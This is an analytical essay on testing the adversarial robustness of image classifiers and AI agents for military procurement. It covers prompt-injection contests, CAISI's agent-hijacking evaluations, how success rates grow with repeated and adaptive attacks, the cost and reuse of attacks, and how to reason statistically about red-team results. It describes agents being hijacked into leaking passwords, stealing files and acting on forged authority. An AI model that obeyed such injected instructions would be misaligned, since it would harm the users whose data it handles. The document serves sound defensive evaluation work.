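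A defence for an image classifier can fail badly when its developer trains and tests it with the same weak attack. A single-step attack usually changes every pixel by the maximum allowed amount. If that maximum is 8, a pixel at brightness 60 becomes 52 or 68, and training on those images never checks a smaller change, such as to 64. The network can learn to classify images with the full change correctly but misclassify those with smaller changes, which an attack that takes several smaller steps will find. In this failure, called catastrophic overfitting, accuracy against the single-step attack keeps rising during training while accuracy against a multi-step attack collapses, sometimes within one pass through the training images. The usual precaution is to run a stronger attack periodically during training and stop if the two accuracies diverge.

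Nasr and colleagues draw the same comparison. In both fields, training on weak or precomputed attacks fails against an adaptive attacker, while training that searches for new attacks as the model changes has given real robustness, though only against the kinds of attack the search covers. SecPO's results only partly fit this account. Qwen3.6-27B trained on attacks that the developers computed in advance against another model, yet it resisted kinds of attack it had not trained on, including the automated search. Those precomputed attacks were strong, which may matter more than whether the search runs during the model's own training.

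### Secret attacks and the supplier's complaint

The obvious remedy is to keep the test attacks secret, as the Pentagon's testers must do with some of their data. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-documented example, a public contest that collected 8,648 successful attacks on 13 models. The organisers published the test environment but withheld most of the attacks. Outsiders can ask them to run the full set on a model.

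Keeping the attacks secret stops a supplier from memorising them, but the attacks still don't adapt to the defence. According to Kurakin and colleagues, recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude fall to fewer than 1% of the attacks carried over from that contest, yet their own attackers beat the latest Gemini model in 34 of 100 scenarios. The scenarios differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a buyer who relied on the secret set alone would have concluded that the problem was nearly solved. The organisers also give AI companies the attacks on their own models so that the companies can improve them. This helps security but makes the set less useful for testing those companies later.

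Secrecy also makes results harder to check. Kurakin and colleagues say that most developers of adaptive attacks release neither code nor attacker models, for fear of misuse, so others cannot rerun the attacks on a new model. The one reproducible open-source tool they found succeeded in 2 of 80 scenarios against an older Gemini model with its external defences on. Their own attacker succeeded in 6, with 25 queries each.

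A supplier will fairly object that it can't build to a test it may not see, or price the risk of failing it. Armour makers know the projectile, the velocity and the number of plates before they bid. The buyer can address this by withholding only the attacks and publishing the rules of the test, including what the attacker can see and change, how many attempts it gets, what counts as success and how the scoring program works. Dziemian and colleagues' release comes close to this, because anyone can run their own attacks in the published environment. Kurakin and colleagues used software to generate scenarios by pairing a user's task with an unrelated action for the attacker to trigger, drawn from 249 tools in 53 subject areas. A buyer could also publish such a generator and draw fresh cases on the day of the test.

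The supplier would still not know how good the attackers will be. The buyer could reduce this uncertainty by paying for a rehearsal in which the same team attacks an early version using different cases.

A supplier that fails should also see the attacks that beat its system, because scoring can be wrong. Chen and colleagues checked 1,024 outputs by hand and found that one benchmark's official scoring rule had counted 67 harmless answers as successful attacks, often because it matched a word that appeared inside a longer word. An error of 6.5 percentage points could easily decide an acceptance test with a 10% limit. However, attacks shown to the supplier are no longer secret.

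### Rotation

The buyer therefore needs a supply of new attacks. Fixed attacks on agents seem to stay effective for a year or two at most. AgentDojo came out in 2024, and Kurakin and colleagues report that by mid-2025 fixed attacks of its kind no longer worked on the leading models. Dziemian and colleagues plan to repeat their contest every quarter, with new scenarios and current models.

Rotation makes scores from different dates hard to compare. A supplier that passed in January and one that failed in June may have equally good systems. To check whether the test has become harder, the buyer can run one unchanged reference model on every new set. If attacks beat that model in 40% of cases in January and 70% in June, the June test was harder. The buyer should not score the supplier as a ratio to the reference model, since a weak reference would distort the result, as it did in DARPA's formula.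 The buyer could reasonably let the supplier test on the set that was current when it signed the contract, and make the newer score a condition of later upgrades.

Attacks can be more effective when they build on earlier ones. When Kurakin and colleagues let an attacker carry lessons from each scenario to the next, resistance in Gemini 3.8 Flash fell to 5%, compared with 35% when the same attacker started each scenario afresh. A real enemy would learn in the same way. The result also undermines the usual confidence calculation, which treats test cases as independent, so the buyer should set the order of the cases and say whether the attacker may carry lessons between them.

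### Independent and paid attackers

In most of these cases, the first favourable score came from the defence's own developers. Hiring outsiders to test a defence now costs less because software does some of the work. *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, a workshop paper, describes AI coding assistants that read the code of three defences, including MELON and Data Sentinel, and devised attacks that raised attack success rates by up to 50–60%.

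Independent testing isn't sufficient, since an outsider with a weak attacker would have given Gemini 4 Argon a perfect score. It isn't strictly necessary either, since Google's own researchers reported the 66%. But a research team can publish a bad result about its employer's model without losing a sale, and a supplier in an acceptance test can't.

OpenAI's testing has a less obvious conflict, because the attacker that helped measure GPT-5.6's robustness was also used to train it. Wallace and colleagues had trained this automated red-teamer, GPT-Red, against a varied group of models, and it found more successful attacks than human red-teamers did on scenarios from the public contest. If GPT-Red tends to overlook some kind of attack, however, GPT-5.6 will have had less training against it, and the measurement may miss the weakness too. OpenAI reduces this problem by also evaluating its models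 in settings unlike those used in training, but a buyer should still use an attacker that played no part in training the model, even if it is somewhat weaker.

Prizes can attract testers whom a buyer wouldn't know to hire. Nasr and colleagues ran a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69%. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two scored below the search. The advantage came from having many people, so hiring one or two average testers would probably add little to a good automated attack.

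Dziemian and colleagues offered $40,000 and drew 464 participants, who made about 272,000 attempts and broke all 13 models. They hid the models' names and varied the order in which each person saw them, so that participants wouldn't concentrate on famous ones. But a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results, and participants could drop a scenario whenever they liked. A scenario may therefore have gone unbroken only because the best people skipped it. A buyer that pays for breaks should also record how much effort each case received and pay a basic fee for work on dull cases.

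The prize money is small compared with the price of a military system. Access is a bigger obstacle, because an armed force can't invite hundreds of strangers to attack an agent connected to classified data. It could hold the contest on an unclassified copy with invented documents and simulated tools, then have a small security-cleared team try the successful attacks on the real system. The copy would need the same model, instructions and permissions as the delivered agent, because a change to any of them can alter which attacks work.

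## Agent-hijacking tests: how success rises with attempts and money

A defence for a language model can score well because the tester tried each attack only once. An enemy who can plant one hostile document can usually plant many more. An attack success rate therefore means little without the attempt budget, which is the number of tries, or the time and money, that the tester allowed the attacker.

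### The January 2025 evaluation

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, the part of NIST now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. It describes tests of agent hijacking, the institute's name for prompt injection against agents. The tested agents were built on Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the models that best resisted such attacks. The testers used AgentDojo, the same set of simulated tasks on which most of the twelve re-tested defences failed.

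CAISI's staff and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks aimed at this model. They developed the attacks on some of the user tasks in AgentDojo's office environment and tested them on tasks they had held back. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's travel, messaging and banking environments, though nobody had designed them for those. An enemy may therefore not need to know much about the agent it is attacking.

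CAISI then looked at five harmful actions, ranging from sending a stranger an innocuous email to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom. The attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average when the testers tried each once, and 80% when they tried each 25 times. Repetition helps because a language model can respond differently to the same text on different runs. Success rates also differed widely between the five actions. File theft succeeded less often than most, but it would do far more damage than the email.

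The model is now two years old, so these percentages are weak evidence about current agents. The rise from 57% to 80% is still useful because it is much smaller than a simple calculation would give.

### What repetition alone should do

If every try has the same chance $p$ of success, and no try affects another, then all $k$ tries fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one success is

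$$S(k)=1-(1-p)^k$$

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success ($p$ = 1%), an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 300. A supplier could truthfully say that its agent resists 99% of attacks, even though an attacker who automates the attempts would probably get through the same day.

With CAISI's 57% success rate, the formula gives an attack less than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing 25 times in a row, yet 20% of attacks did. The likely explanation is that 57% is an average over very different cases. As a hypothetical example, if each attempt succeeded 71% of the time in four-fifths of the cases and never in the rest, the average success rate would be 57% on the first attempt and 80% after 25. Any variation between cases makes the success rate after repeated attempts lower than the formula predicts, because attacks succeed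 early in the easy cases and later attempts go to the hard ones.

In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how repeated attempts affect jailbreak success, using 159 harmful requests and up to 1,000 tries at each. In one of their tests on GPT-4.1-mini, 92.6% of the requests succeeded at least once within 1,000 tries.

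A tester who can run only 100 tries per request might estimate a separate $p$ for each request, apply the formula to each and average the results. This gave 77.2%, which is too low because any request that fails all 100 tries gets an estimated $p$ of 0. A request with a true success rate of 0.5% has a 61% chance of failing 100 times in a row, but less than a 1% chance of failing 1,000 times in a row.

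Feng and colleagues instead assume that $p$ varies smoothly from request to request, following a standard statistical curve called a Beta distribution. The share of requests still unbroken then shrinks roughly as a power of the number of tries. If $S(n)$ is the success rate measured after $n$ tries, the estimate for a larger number $k$ is

$$S(k)\approx 1-\big(1-S(n)\big)\Big(\frac{n}{k}\Big)^{\alpha}$$

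where the tester estimates $\alpha$ from the same $n$ tries. Across twelve combinations of attack, model and judge, this cut the average error in predicting success at 1,000 tries from 12.0 percentage points to 1.7.

In a hypothetical case where 100 tries break half the scenarios and $\alpha$ is 0.4, the estimate for 1,000 tries is 80%, while the simple formula with one shared $p$ gives 99.9%. A buyer could use the better estimate to extrapolate from a short test, as long as the enemy uses the method the buyer tested. Feng and colleagues also found that one attack did worse than another on the first try but better by the fifteenth, so a ranking of attacks or defences based on a single try can reverse with more tries.

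### An attacker who learns

All of this assumes that the attacker learns nothing from failure. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, tests attackers that can learn. It has 21 scenarios, such as a coding assistant that can see an earlier user's password, or a conference reviewer that reads a rebuttal containing forged scores. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attacked itself and the other two, in 945 contests in total. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and saw the defender's earlier replies, while the defender remembered nothing from earlier rounds.

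| Rounds counted | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | All three | Simple formula, from round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% | 3.7% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 5.1% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% | 9.0% | 3.1% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 11.4% | 4.7% |

A buyer who scored only the first round would have seen almost nothing wrong with any of the models. The attack success rate was still rising at round 15, when the team stopped to save computation.

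The conference abstract by Jain and colleagues gives 8.3% to 19.0% after 15 rounds instead of 7.9% to 16.8%. A change in the scoring rule can easily shift the result by that much. The overall rate rose from 11.4% to 16.1% when the team also counted protected text that appeared anywhere in an answer, including in a refusal.

Here the measured curve lies above the simple formula, whereas CAISI's lay below it. The formula's starting point is uncertain because it rests on three first-round successes in 945 contests. A separate experiment, though small, is better evidence that learning matters. On three scenarios, attackers given 15 tries won 13 of 36 contests when they could see their earlier tries and the replies, and none of 36 when they couldn't.

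Google DeepMind's attack on its own Gemini 4 Argon weakly supports the same conclusion. The model's resistance was 87% after 150 queries and 66% after 320. If each query had the same chance of success, resistance after 320 queries would have been about 74%.

In another of the benchmark's experiments, attackers given the same instructions won 57% of contests when the defender started afresh each round and 31% when it remembered the conversation. An agent that opens every intercepted document in a new session has no such memory, so testing it in a continuous conversation would overstate its robustness.

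### Hundreds of thousands of human attempts

Public contests involve much longer runs. In Dziemian and colleagues' contest, the share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 across 37 scenarios, or roughly 324 per scenario. If every attempt had the same 0.5% chance, they would have broken about 30 scenarios, but they broke 13. Part of the gap arises because participants chose where to focus, but some scenarios were evidently much harder than others. Participants broke all 37 scenarios against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

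For every model, the total number of successes rose almost linearly with the number of attempts, so attackers weren't running out of successful attacks. But the total includes repeated breaks of the same scenario, so it doesn't show that the remaining scenarios would eventually have been broken.

For some models the line became steeper between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, probably because someone found an attack that worked widely. The most successful family of attacks was 63 nearly identical texts from one participant, which worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. Once someone finds such an attack, later attempts are no longer independent.

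An earlier contest, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), collected 1.8 million attacks on agents built with 22 models. About 3% succeeded. The organisers built a benchmark from the results, and its attacks succeeded against nearly every agent they tested. A supplier and a critic could therefore accurately quote very different figures, depending on whether they counted successful attacks or defeated agents.

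CAISI helped to analyse the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran. Its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that such contests are particularly useful for testing models that already resist known fixed attacks. In a CAISI evaluation published by NIST, agents using the most secure DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents using leading American models. In 2026 CAISI found that GLM-5.2, a newer Chinese model with published weights, appeared potentially more robust to hijacking than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated.

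### Measuring effort instead of success

How many times as likely one agent is to be hijacked as another depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. For example, if each independent attempt has a 0.5% chance of hijacking one agent and a 6% chance of hijacking another, the second is 12 times as likely to be hijacked on a single attempt. Over 100 attempts, the chances of at least one success are 39% and 99.8%, a ratio of 2.5, and over 500 they are close to equal. The average number of attempts needed for a first success is 200 for the first agent and about 17 for the second, so this measure still shows the twelvefold difference when the attacker has many attempts.

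Measuring the effort an attack takes also lets evaluators compare it with an enemy's resources. Common Criteria has long rated smartcards by the strength of attacker they withstand, and a commander can make more sense of "a skilled team needs three months" than of a 4% success rate. An enemy will probably choose another route, such as bribing a clerk, if it costs less than breaking the agent.

Testers can measure effort in queries, expert hours or money. Queries are the easiest to record. In the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, attackers needed about 200 attempts per success against Opus 4.5 and 12 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the 21-scenario benchmark, the three automated attackers used 13,189 rounds to win 108 contests, an average of 122 per win.

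The cost of a successful attack is harder to measure. Jain and colleagues didn't record what their contests cost, but they estimate that the models processed about 110 million tokens, the short pieces of text by which suppliers usually charge. Each win took, on average, about a million tokens and an hour of running time. At a hypothetical price of $5 per million tokens, a successful attack would cost about $5, not counting pay for the staff who built the system.

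The contest's $40,000 prize fund gives a similarly low figure, about $4.60 per successful attack. Spread evenly over all attempts, the fund comes to about $29 per success against Opus 4.5 and $1.70 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the prizes averaged only $86 per participant over three weeks. People took part for reasons other than pay, and a government that hired them would spend much more. Measuring effort in expert hours would avoid this problem, but CAISI's account of the attacks that reached 81% doesn't include how long the red team took to write them.

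Nobody broke 24 of the 37 scenarios on Opus 4.5, so the effort needed for a typical scenario is unknown, except that it exceeds what participants spent. Averaging the effort over the other 13 would leave out the cases where the model did best. Testers can instead report the share of scenarios still unbroken after 100 attempts, after 300 and so on.

An average attack cost can also hide the enemy's cheapest attack. Jain and colleagues added one paragraph to the defenders' instructions, telling them to distrust later additions that contradict the main text. At almost no cost, this cut successful attacks across six scenarios from 110 of 270 to 70. Successes fell from 23 of 90 to none in the two scenarios that relied on forged authority, but stayed at 18 of 45 in the scenario with the stolen password. The defence therefore raised the average cost of an attack without making the password harder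 to steal. An estimate of attack effort is useful only for a stated goal.

Opus 4.6 had the lowest overall attack success rate in the benchmark, but in a larger follow-up it revealed the password in 38 of 60 contests, compared with 12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Forged reviewer scores never fooled Opus 4.6 but fooled Gemini 2.5 Pro 47 times. An air force worried about leaks and one worried about forged orders should rank the two models differently.

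### Prices fall, attacks spread, and states can pay

The effort needed for a successful attack depends on the attacker. With the same 15 rounds against the same defenders, Opus 4.6 won 53 of 315 contests as the attacker and GPT-5.4 won 17. A test with only GPT-5.4 would have suggested that beating the defenders took about three times as much effort. Commercial models also refuse to write some attacks, and a hostile state could use a model trained not to refuse.

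Computing gets cheaper and attackers improve, so any figure for the effort an attack takes should also include a date. If the price of tokens falls by half and the newest model needs half as many rounds, an attack that cost $1,000 when the buyer accepted the agent would then cost $250. Human labour doesn't get cheaper in the same way, but software can replace it. In early 2025 Rando and colleagues wrote that manual attacks still outperformed automated ones at finding a model's worst failures. OpenAI's GPT-Red has since outperformed human attackers in some scenarios.

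The second difficulty is reuse. If an attack costs $F$ to find and $u$ to carry out, then over $m$ uses each one costs

$$\frac{F}{m}+u$$

A hypothetical attack that takes $50,000 to find and $10 to use costs $50,010 the first time, but an average of $60 per agent across 1,000 agents. A single "cost to break" figure is misleading unless the tester also reports how well the attack works when reused.

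When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks against the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. For Opus 4.5, an attacker's chance of success per try therefore rises from about 0.5% when searching for a working attack to 50% or more when reusing one.

Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while none of those collected from the weakest open-weight model worked on Opus 4.5. Money spent on breaking the strongest model therefore also helps to break the others. Reuse was less reliable in the benchmark by Jain and colleagues, where replaying a successful series of inputs worked 67% of the time against the same model and 12% against a different one.

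The third objection is that a state can outspend any test. A buyer might spend $100,000 on attackers, while an intelligence service trying to mislead a targeting agent could spend a hundred times that. No affordable test would show that such an enemy will fail, and a dollar threshold could lead buyers to assume a safety margin that doesn't exist.

Besides money, a state attacker needs a way to get its text in front of the real agent. Every failed attempt also leaves hostile instructions in a log where somebody may find them, so even an enemy with an unlimited budget may get only a few live attempts. If it can obtain the model, though, it can rehearse many times on a copy. Assuming independent tries, an unrehearsed attack that works 0.5% of the time has about a 1.5% chance of succeeding at least once in three live tries. If the enemy first finds an attack that works half the time, that chance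 rises to 87.5%.

A tester can measure these separately by letting the attackers practise on a copy for a stated time and then allowing them a handful of tries on the system the buyer will use. The copy has to match that system, and Rando and colleagues point out that companies often update the models behind commercial services without announcing it. An update can make an enemy's rehearsed attack fail, but it also makes the buyer's measurement out of date.

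## What the cases have in common, and what a robustness clause would have to say

A buyer of armour plate, an image classifier or an AI agent needs to know who chose the attacker, what the testers counted, whether the seller had to meet a set threshold, and whether the result held against a better attacker.

| Case | Who chose the attacker | What testers measured | Required number | Effect of a better attacker |
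|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon testing manual | Nobody: each program decides | Each program decides | None | No figure to attack |
| Body armour | The services, by naming a bullet and its speed | Penetrations in 60 plates | 90% confidence of stopping at least 90% of first shots | None: the named bullet stays the same |
| Common Criteria | Whoever writes the product's security claims | Effort of the easiest attack that works | The claimed level | Publishing an attack lowers the rating |
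| DARPA's GARD | DARPA and its evaluator | Share of lost accuracy that a defence recovers | Research targets only | One Armory defence scored 0.89 under one attack and 0.18 under a stronger one |
| Published image defences | The defence's developers | Accuracy under attack | None | Most collapsed, for example from 80% to 30% |
| Mądry's classifier | Its developers | Accuracy within 8/255 | None | 47% fell to 44% |
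| Patches on vehicles | The researchers | Missed vehicles or lower confidence | None | No published re-test |
| Mathematical proofs | Whoever writes the property | Share of inputs with a proof | None in the free text of ISO/IEC 24029 | None within the stated limits |
| Language-model defences | The defence's developers | Success of fixed attacks | None | Attack success rose from 0–28% to 71–99% on AgentDojo |
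| Agent hijacking | CAISI and contest organisers | Success per try and over many tries | None | 11% rose to 81% with new attacks |

Only the armour protocol and Common Criteria make approval depend on a number, and in both, somebody other than the seller carries out the attack. Independence alone doesn't explain which figures lasted. Mądry's group chose its own attacker, as the developers of the failed image defences did, but its score fell by three points while some of the failed defences' scores fell by fifty. The group's threat model put a firm limit on what an attacker could change, and its first test had already come close to the worst change within that limit. Most of the failed defences had the same kind of limit, but their developers had tested few of the changes it allowed. Attacks on agents have no firm limit of this kind on what the attacker can change.

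### From one red team to an enemy

If a red team attacks a system 300 times and never succeeds, the buyer can say with 95% confidence that this team's success rate is at most about 1%, as long as the attempts are independent and the team keeps working the same way. That limit does not apply to an enemy, who has other ideas and probably more time.

To say anything about the next team, the buyer has to count teams instead of tries. If three independent teams all fail, the same reasoning gives

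$$1-0.05^{1/3}\approx 0.63$$

so the result is compatible with up to 63% of such teams breaking the system. Five failed teams would lower the bound to 45%, and it would take 29 to bring it below 10%. Few programs could afford that, and even then the bound would cover only teams like those the buyer hired.

Kaur (2026) makes the same point about counting in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. An expert who sends a hundred probes, each shaped by the last, has run one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over. Tries from a fixed list can also overlap, because test writers often produce many variations on a few templates. With 25 variations per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, the usual correction divides the sample size by 3.4, so 300 tries count as roughly 88 independent ones.

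Three teams can be stronger evidence if the buyer knows how good they are. Let $q_1$ be the chance that a team breaks a system that really is weak, and $q_0$ the chance that it breaks one that is acceptably strong. If $n$ independent teams all fail, the odds that the system is weak change by the factor

$$\left(\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right)^n$$

Kaur's illustrative values give a team a 0.9 chance of breaking a weak system and a 0.1 chance of breaking a strong one. Each team's failure then divides the odds that the system is weak by nine, and three failures divide them by 729. A buyer who started at even odds would end with about a 0.14% chance that the system is weak. If the chances were 0.9 and 0.85, three failures would divide the odds only by about 3.4, because a team that breaks nearly every system reveals little about which ones are weak.

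This looks far better than the 63% bound only because it assumes the two rates are known. Kaur proposes measuring $q_1$ on a positive control, a reference model known to have the weakness. If the buyer gives one such model to three teams and all of them break it, the buyer can conclude with 95% confidence only that $q_1$ is at least 37%. With 37% in place of 90%, three failures to break the real system divide the odds by about three. The buyer can estimate $q_1$ more precisely by testing each team on many weak models, which is practical for small classifiers. The estimate is still misleading if the real system's weakness is unlike those in the controls. $q_0$ is harder to measure because nobody can be sure that a reference model is strong.

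### How far red teams differ

The calculation for three teams matters more because competent attackers differ considerably in skill. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), about 15% of the participants produced about 80% of the attacks, and some participants obtained more harmful answers than others. In a 2025 contest described in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (2025), 72 players, roughly a third of the total, solved all 11 challenges, and many others solved very few.

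A large number of testers is therefore weak evidence of a strong test. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a jailbreak defence whose developers invited 405 people to attack a prototype. Some never took part, and reported experience ranged from beginner to full-time bounty hunter. Nasr and colleagues warn that judging a system by the average human attacker in an open contest can make it look safer than it is, since most entries may come from novices or from people who submit the same thing repeatedly. An enemy would assign its best people, so the buyer should score the system on the most damaging attack.

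Results from the same attacker can vary from run to run. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), each AI model searched software for security flaws twice. Depending on the model, 35% to 83% of all the flaws it found turned up in both runs. A single run found, on average, 68% to 91% of the combined total. A buyer who uses an AI agent as the attacker should run it several times and combine the results.

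Different attackers can also share blind spots, which more runs won't reveal. *HoF-Bench* (2026) gave ten AI models real software flaws to rediscover. All ten found 21 of the flaws, and all ten missed another 11, nine of which were in programs written in C. Software flaws aren't evasion attacks, but three security firms that read the same papers and run the same tools could easily share blind spots too. Human testers often miss the unnatural inputs that automated white-box attacks find, according to *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025). Three teams with different methods are therefore more useful than three with the same one.

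### Estimating what nobody has found

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Two red teams can do the same with weaknesses. If one team finds $a$, the other finds $b$, and $c$ are common to both, the estimated total is

$$\frac{ab}{c}$$

If one team finds 20 weaknesses and the other finds 15, with 10 in common, the estimated total is 30. The teams have found 25 different weaknesses, so about five remain. According to USENIX (2015), an association for computing research, a 1993 paper explored this method for software design reviews. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes it alongside a related method, in which the buyer plants known flaws and measures what share the testers find.

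The formula assumes that every weakness is equally hard to find. If a system has 20 easy weaknesses, each of which a team finds 90% of the time, and 20 hard ones, each of which it finds 10% of the time, then two teams will find 20 each on average, with 16.4 in common. The estimated total is 400/16.4, or about 24. Together the teams have found 23.6 different weaknesses, so less than one appears to remain, but the true number is more than 16. A capable enemy would also look for the hard ones.

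Studies of software inspections agree that the estimates tend to be too low. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, attribute this to unmet assumptions, and they needed a correction based on past experience to improve the result. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) point out that few studies had compared predictions of remaining defects with the actual number.

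*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) rejects the method for flaws found by fuzzing (feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs), because it is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same flaw and because the two searches aren't independent. The first problem is worse for adversarial patterns. Two paint schemes that hide a lorry might exploit one weakness or two, and the total depends on how the buyer counts them.

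Another approach is to estimate the chance that the next try will reveal a new kind of behaviour. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the estimator during wartime codebreaking, and *STADS* (2018) applies it to software testing. If testers make $n$ tries and $f_1$ kinds of behaviour have appeared exactly once, the chance that the next try shows a new kind is about $f_1/n$. After 10,000 tries with 40 such kinds, the chance is 0.4%. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) adds that if no error has appeared, $f_1/n$ is an upper bound on the chance that the next input will expose one. This gives the buyer a sensible rule for when to stop paying a team. The estimate applies only to that team's next try, so the count has to start again for a new team with another method.

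Overlap also affects whether fixing a published attack helps. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) cites earlier work showing that people independently rediscovered only 1% to 9% of software vulnerabilities, although a later study put the rate higher. If the rate for evasion attacks were similarly low, fixing everything one red team found would remove few of the attacks an enemy's team would find. But the paper also found that people rediscover severe vulnerabilities more often than others, so fixes may help most against the most severe attacks.

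### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A test may find no failures because they are rare. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a project mostly from Anthropic, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how often failures occur without running millions of tries. They estimate how likely each attack is to work, even if it has failed every time so far.

In their data, the highest of these probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of attacks grows. If the probability is written as one in $10^k$, each tenfold increase in the number of attacks shrinks $k$ by the same factor. For example, if the best of 100 attacks works one time in $10^6$ and the best of 1,000 works one time in $10^4$, $k$ has shrunk by a third, so it should shrink to 2.67 for 10,000 attacks and 1.78 for 100,000. The best of 100,000 would then work about one time in 60, though a test that tried each of 1,000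 attacks once would almost certainly have recorded no success.

When Jones and colleagues used 900 attacks to forecast the risk from 90,000, their forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of misuse cases. If the forecast matched a buyer's 1% limit, the true risk could be 0.1% or 10%. The buyer could still use the forecast to see whether risk rises steeply with more attacks, even if no attack succeeded in testing.

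Other methods need fewer samples to measure a rare failure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling, in which testers make failures more common in the sample and then correct the estimate to compensate. Its estimates from 1,000 samples usually matched ordinary estimates from 10,000. But Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, warn that in the rarest cases such estimators can be biased or collapse to zero, which a seller could easily mistake for evidence of robustness.

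All these forecasts hold the attacker fixed. Jones and colleagues assume attackers who don't adapt and who draw their attacks from the same source as the tester. Feng and colleagues, who extrapolated from 100 tries to 1,000, note that their fitted curve is specific to one combination of attacker, target and judge. A forecast can therefore replace many repetitions by one team, but not testing by a second team.

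### Three positions on the number

People who have thought about this disagree on where a robustness figure belongs.

One position is that a numeric threshold works if the threat model is fixed. Chouldechova and colleagues give conditions for this, though they write about comparing systems, not about contracts. Two rates are comparable only if they estimate the same quantity and the measurements are valid. In one of their examples, a published study reported success rates of 89% for one attack and 31% for another, but the first counted the best of 392 responses and the second a single response. They also show that a judge with 80% accuracy on each of two equally vulnerable systems can score one at 46% and the other at 60%, because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each. A threshold is also a comparison, so a contract that sets a maximum attack success rate of 50% without specifying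 the number of tries and the judge could accept one of these systems and reject the other.

Kaur's arithmetic supports the same position for common failures. If the failure rate of concern is 1%, a few hundred independent tries without a failure are real evidence, and the buyer can calculate before the test how strong that evidence would be. For failures that happen once in 100,000 tries, Kaur concludes that no passive test of feasible size would be enough, and that the buyer needs another kind of evidence.

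The second position is that a contract can only require a process. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, comes closest to it. It recommends that contracts require suppliers to share their design techniques, and that testers and contractors have common simulation tools, possibly with shared models of the adversary. It also recommends that program offices keep revising the metrics with testers and operators as the mission changes. CNAS doesn't argue that thresholds are impossible, but a metric that the parties keep revising is hard to use as a pass mark.

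A contracting officer can check whether a supplier has met a process requirement, such as handing over the model's weights. But a supplier can meet every such requirement and still deliver a detector that a printed sheet defeats, and the buyer would have to pay for it.

In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) hold the third position, that the number belongs in an assurance case. An assurance case has claims about what must hold, evidence that bears on them, and an argument for why the test evidence applies in the field. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight underlying assumptions about the system under test, such as that its behaviour is repeatable and that evidence stays current. Agents weaken all eight. For example, an agent that remembers earlier work is a different test article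 a week later even if nobody has changed it. They conclude that test results can satisfy the process without justifying a claim about the fielded system. Narrower claims, such as one limited to a defined mission, can still be justified.

Browne and Bailey (2025) take a position between the first and the third in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*. They want military AI to pass five gates before deployment, including "justified confidence". That gate requires documented tests and known limits, and leaves decision-makers to judge whether, say, a 5% error rate is tolerable for a particular weapon.

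The practical objection to an assurance case in a contract is that a supplier can always produce an argument, and a buyer who withholds payment because the argument is unconvincing will probably end up in a dispute that a number would have avoided. But paying for a system and using it in war are separate decisions, and Richard and colleagues write about the second. For a detector whose weights stay fixed, a pass mark can settle whether to pay, and the commander can then weigh the result with everything else known about the enemy. For an agent with a memory, the number goes out of date so quickly that the contract would have to rely mostly on terms covering access, effort and re-testing.

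### A sample clause for an aerial vehicle detector

The clause below is an illustration. No armed force has adopted it, its numbers are invented, and a lawyer would need to rewrite it. It covers software that finds vehicles in pictures taken by a drone, and an enemy might capture the drone.

> 1. Configuration. The Supplier shall deliver the detector's weights, image-processing code and number format, with one command that runs the whole system on an image. The parties shall record a cryptographic fingerprint of these files before testing starts. The test result applies only to files with that fingerprint.

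Mądry's group also fingerprinted its secret weights as a precaution. The single command spares the attackers most of the rebuilding that slowed the 2018 re-evaluation of image defences. The buyer can also use the files after delivery. Browne and Bailey want programs to secure data rights in the contract so that the military isn't left with a model it can't inspect or update.

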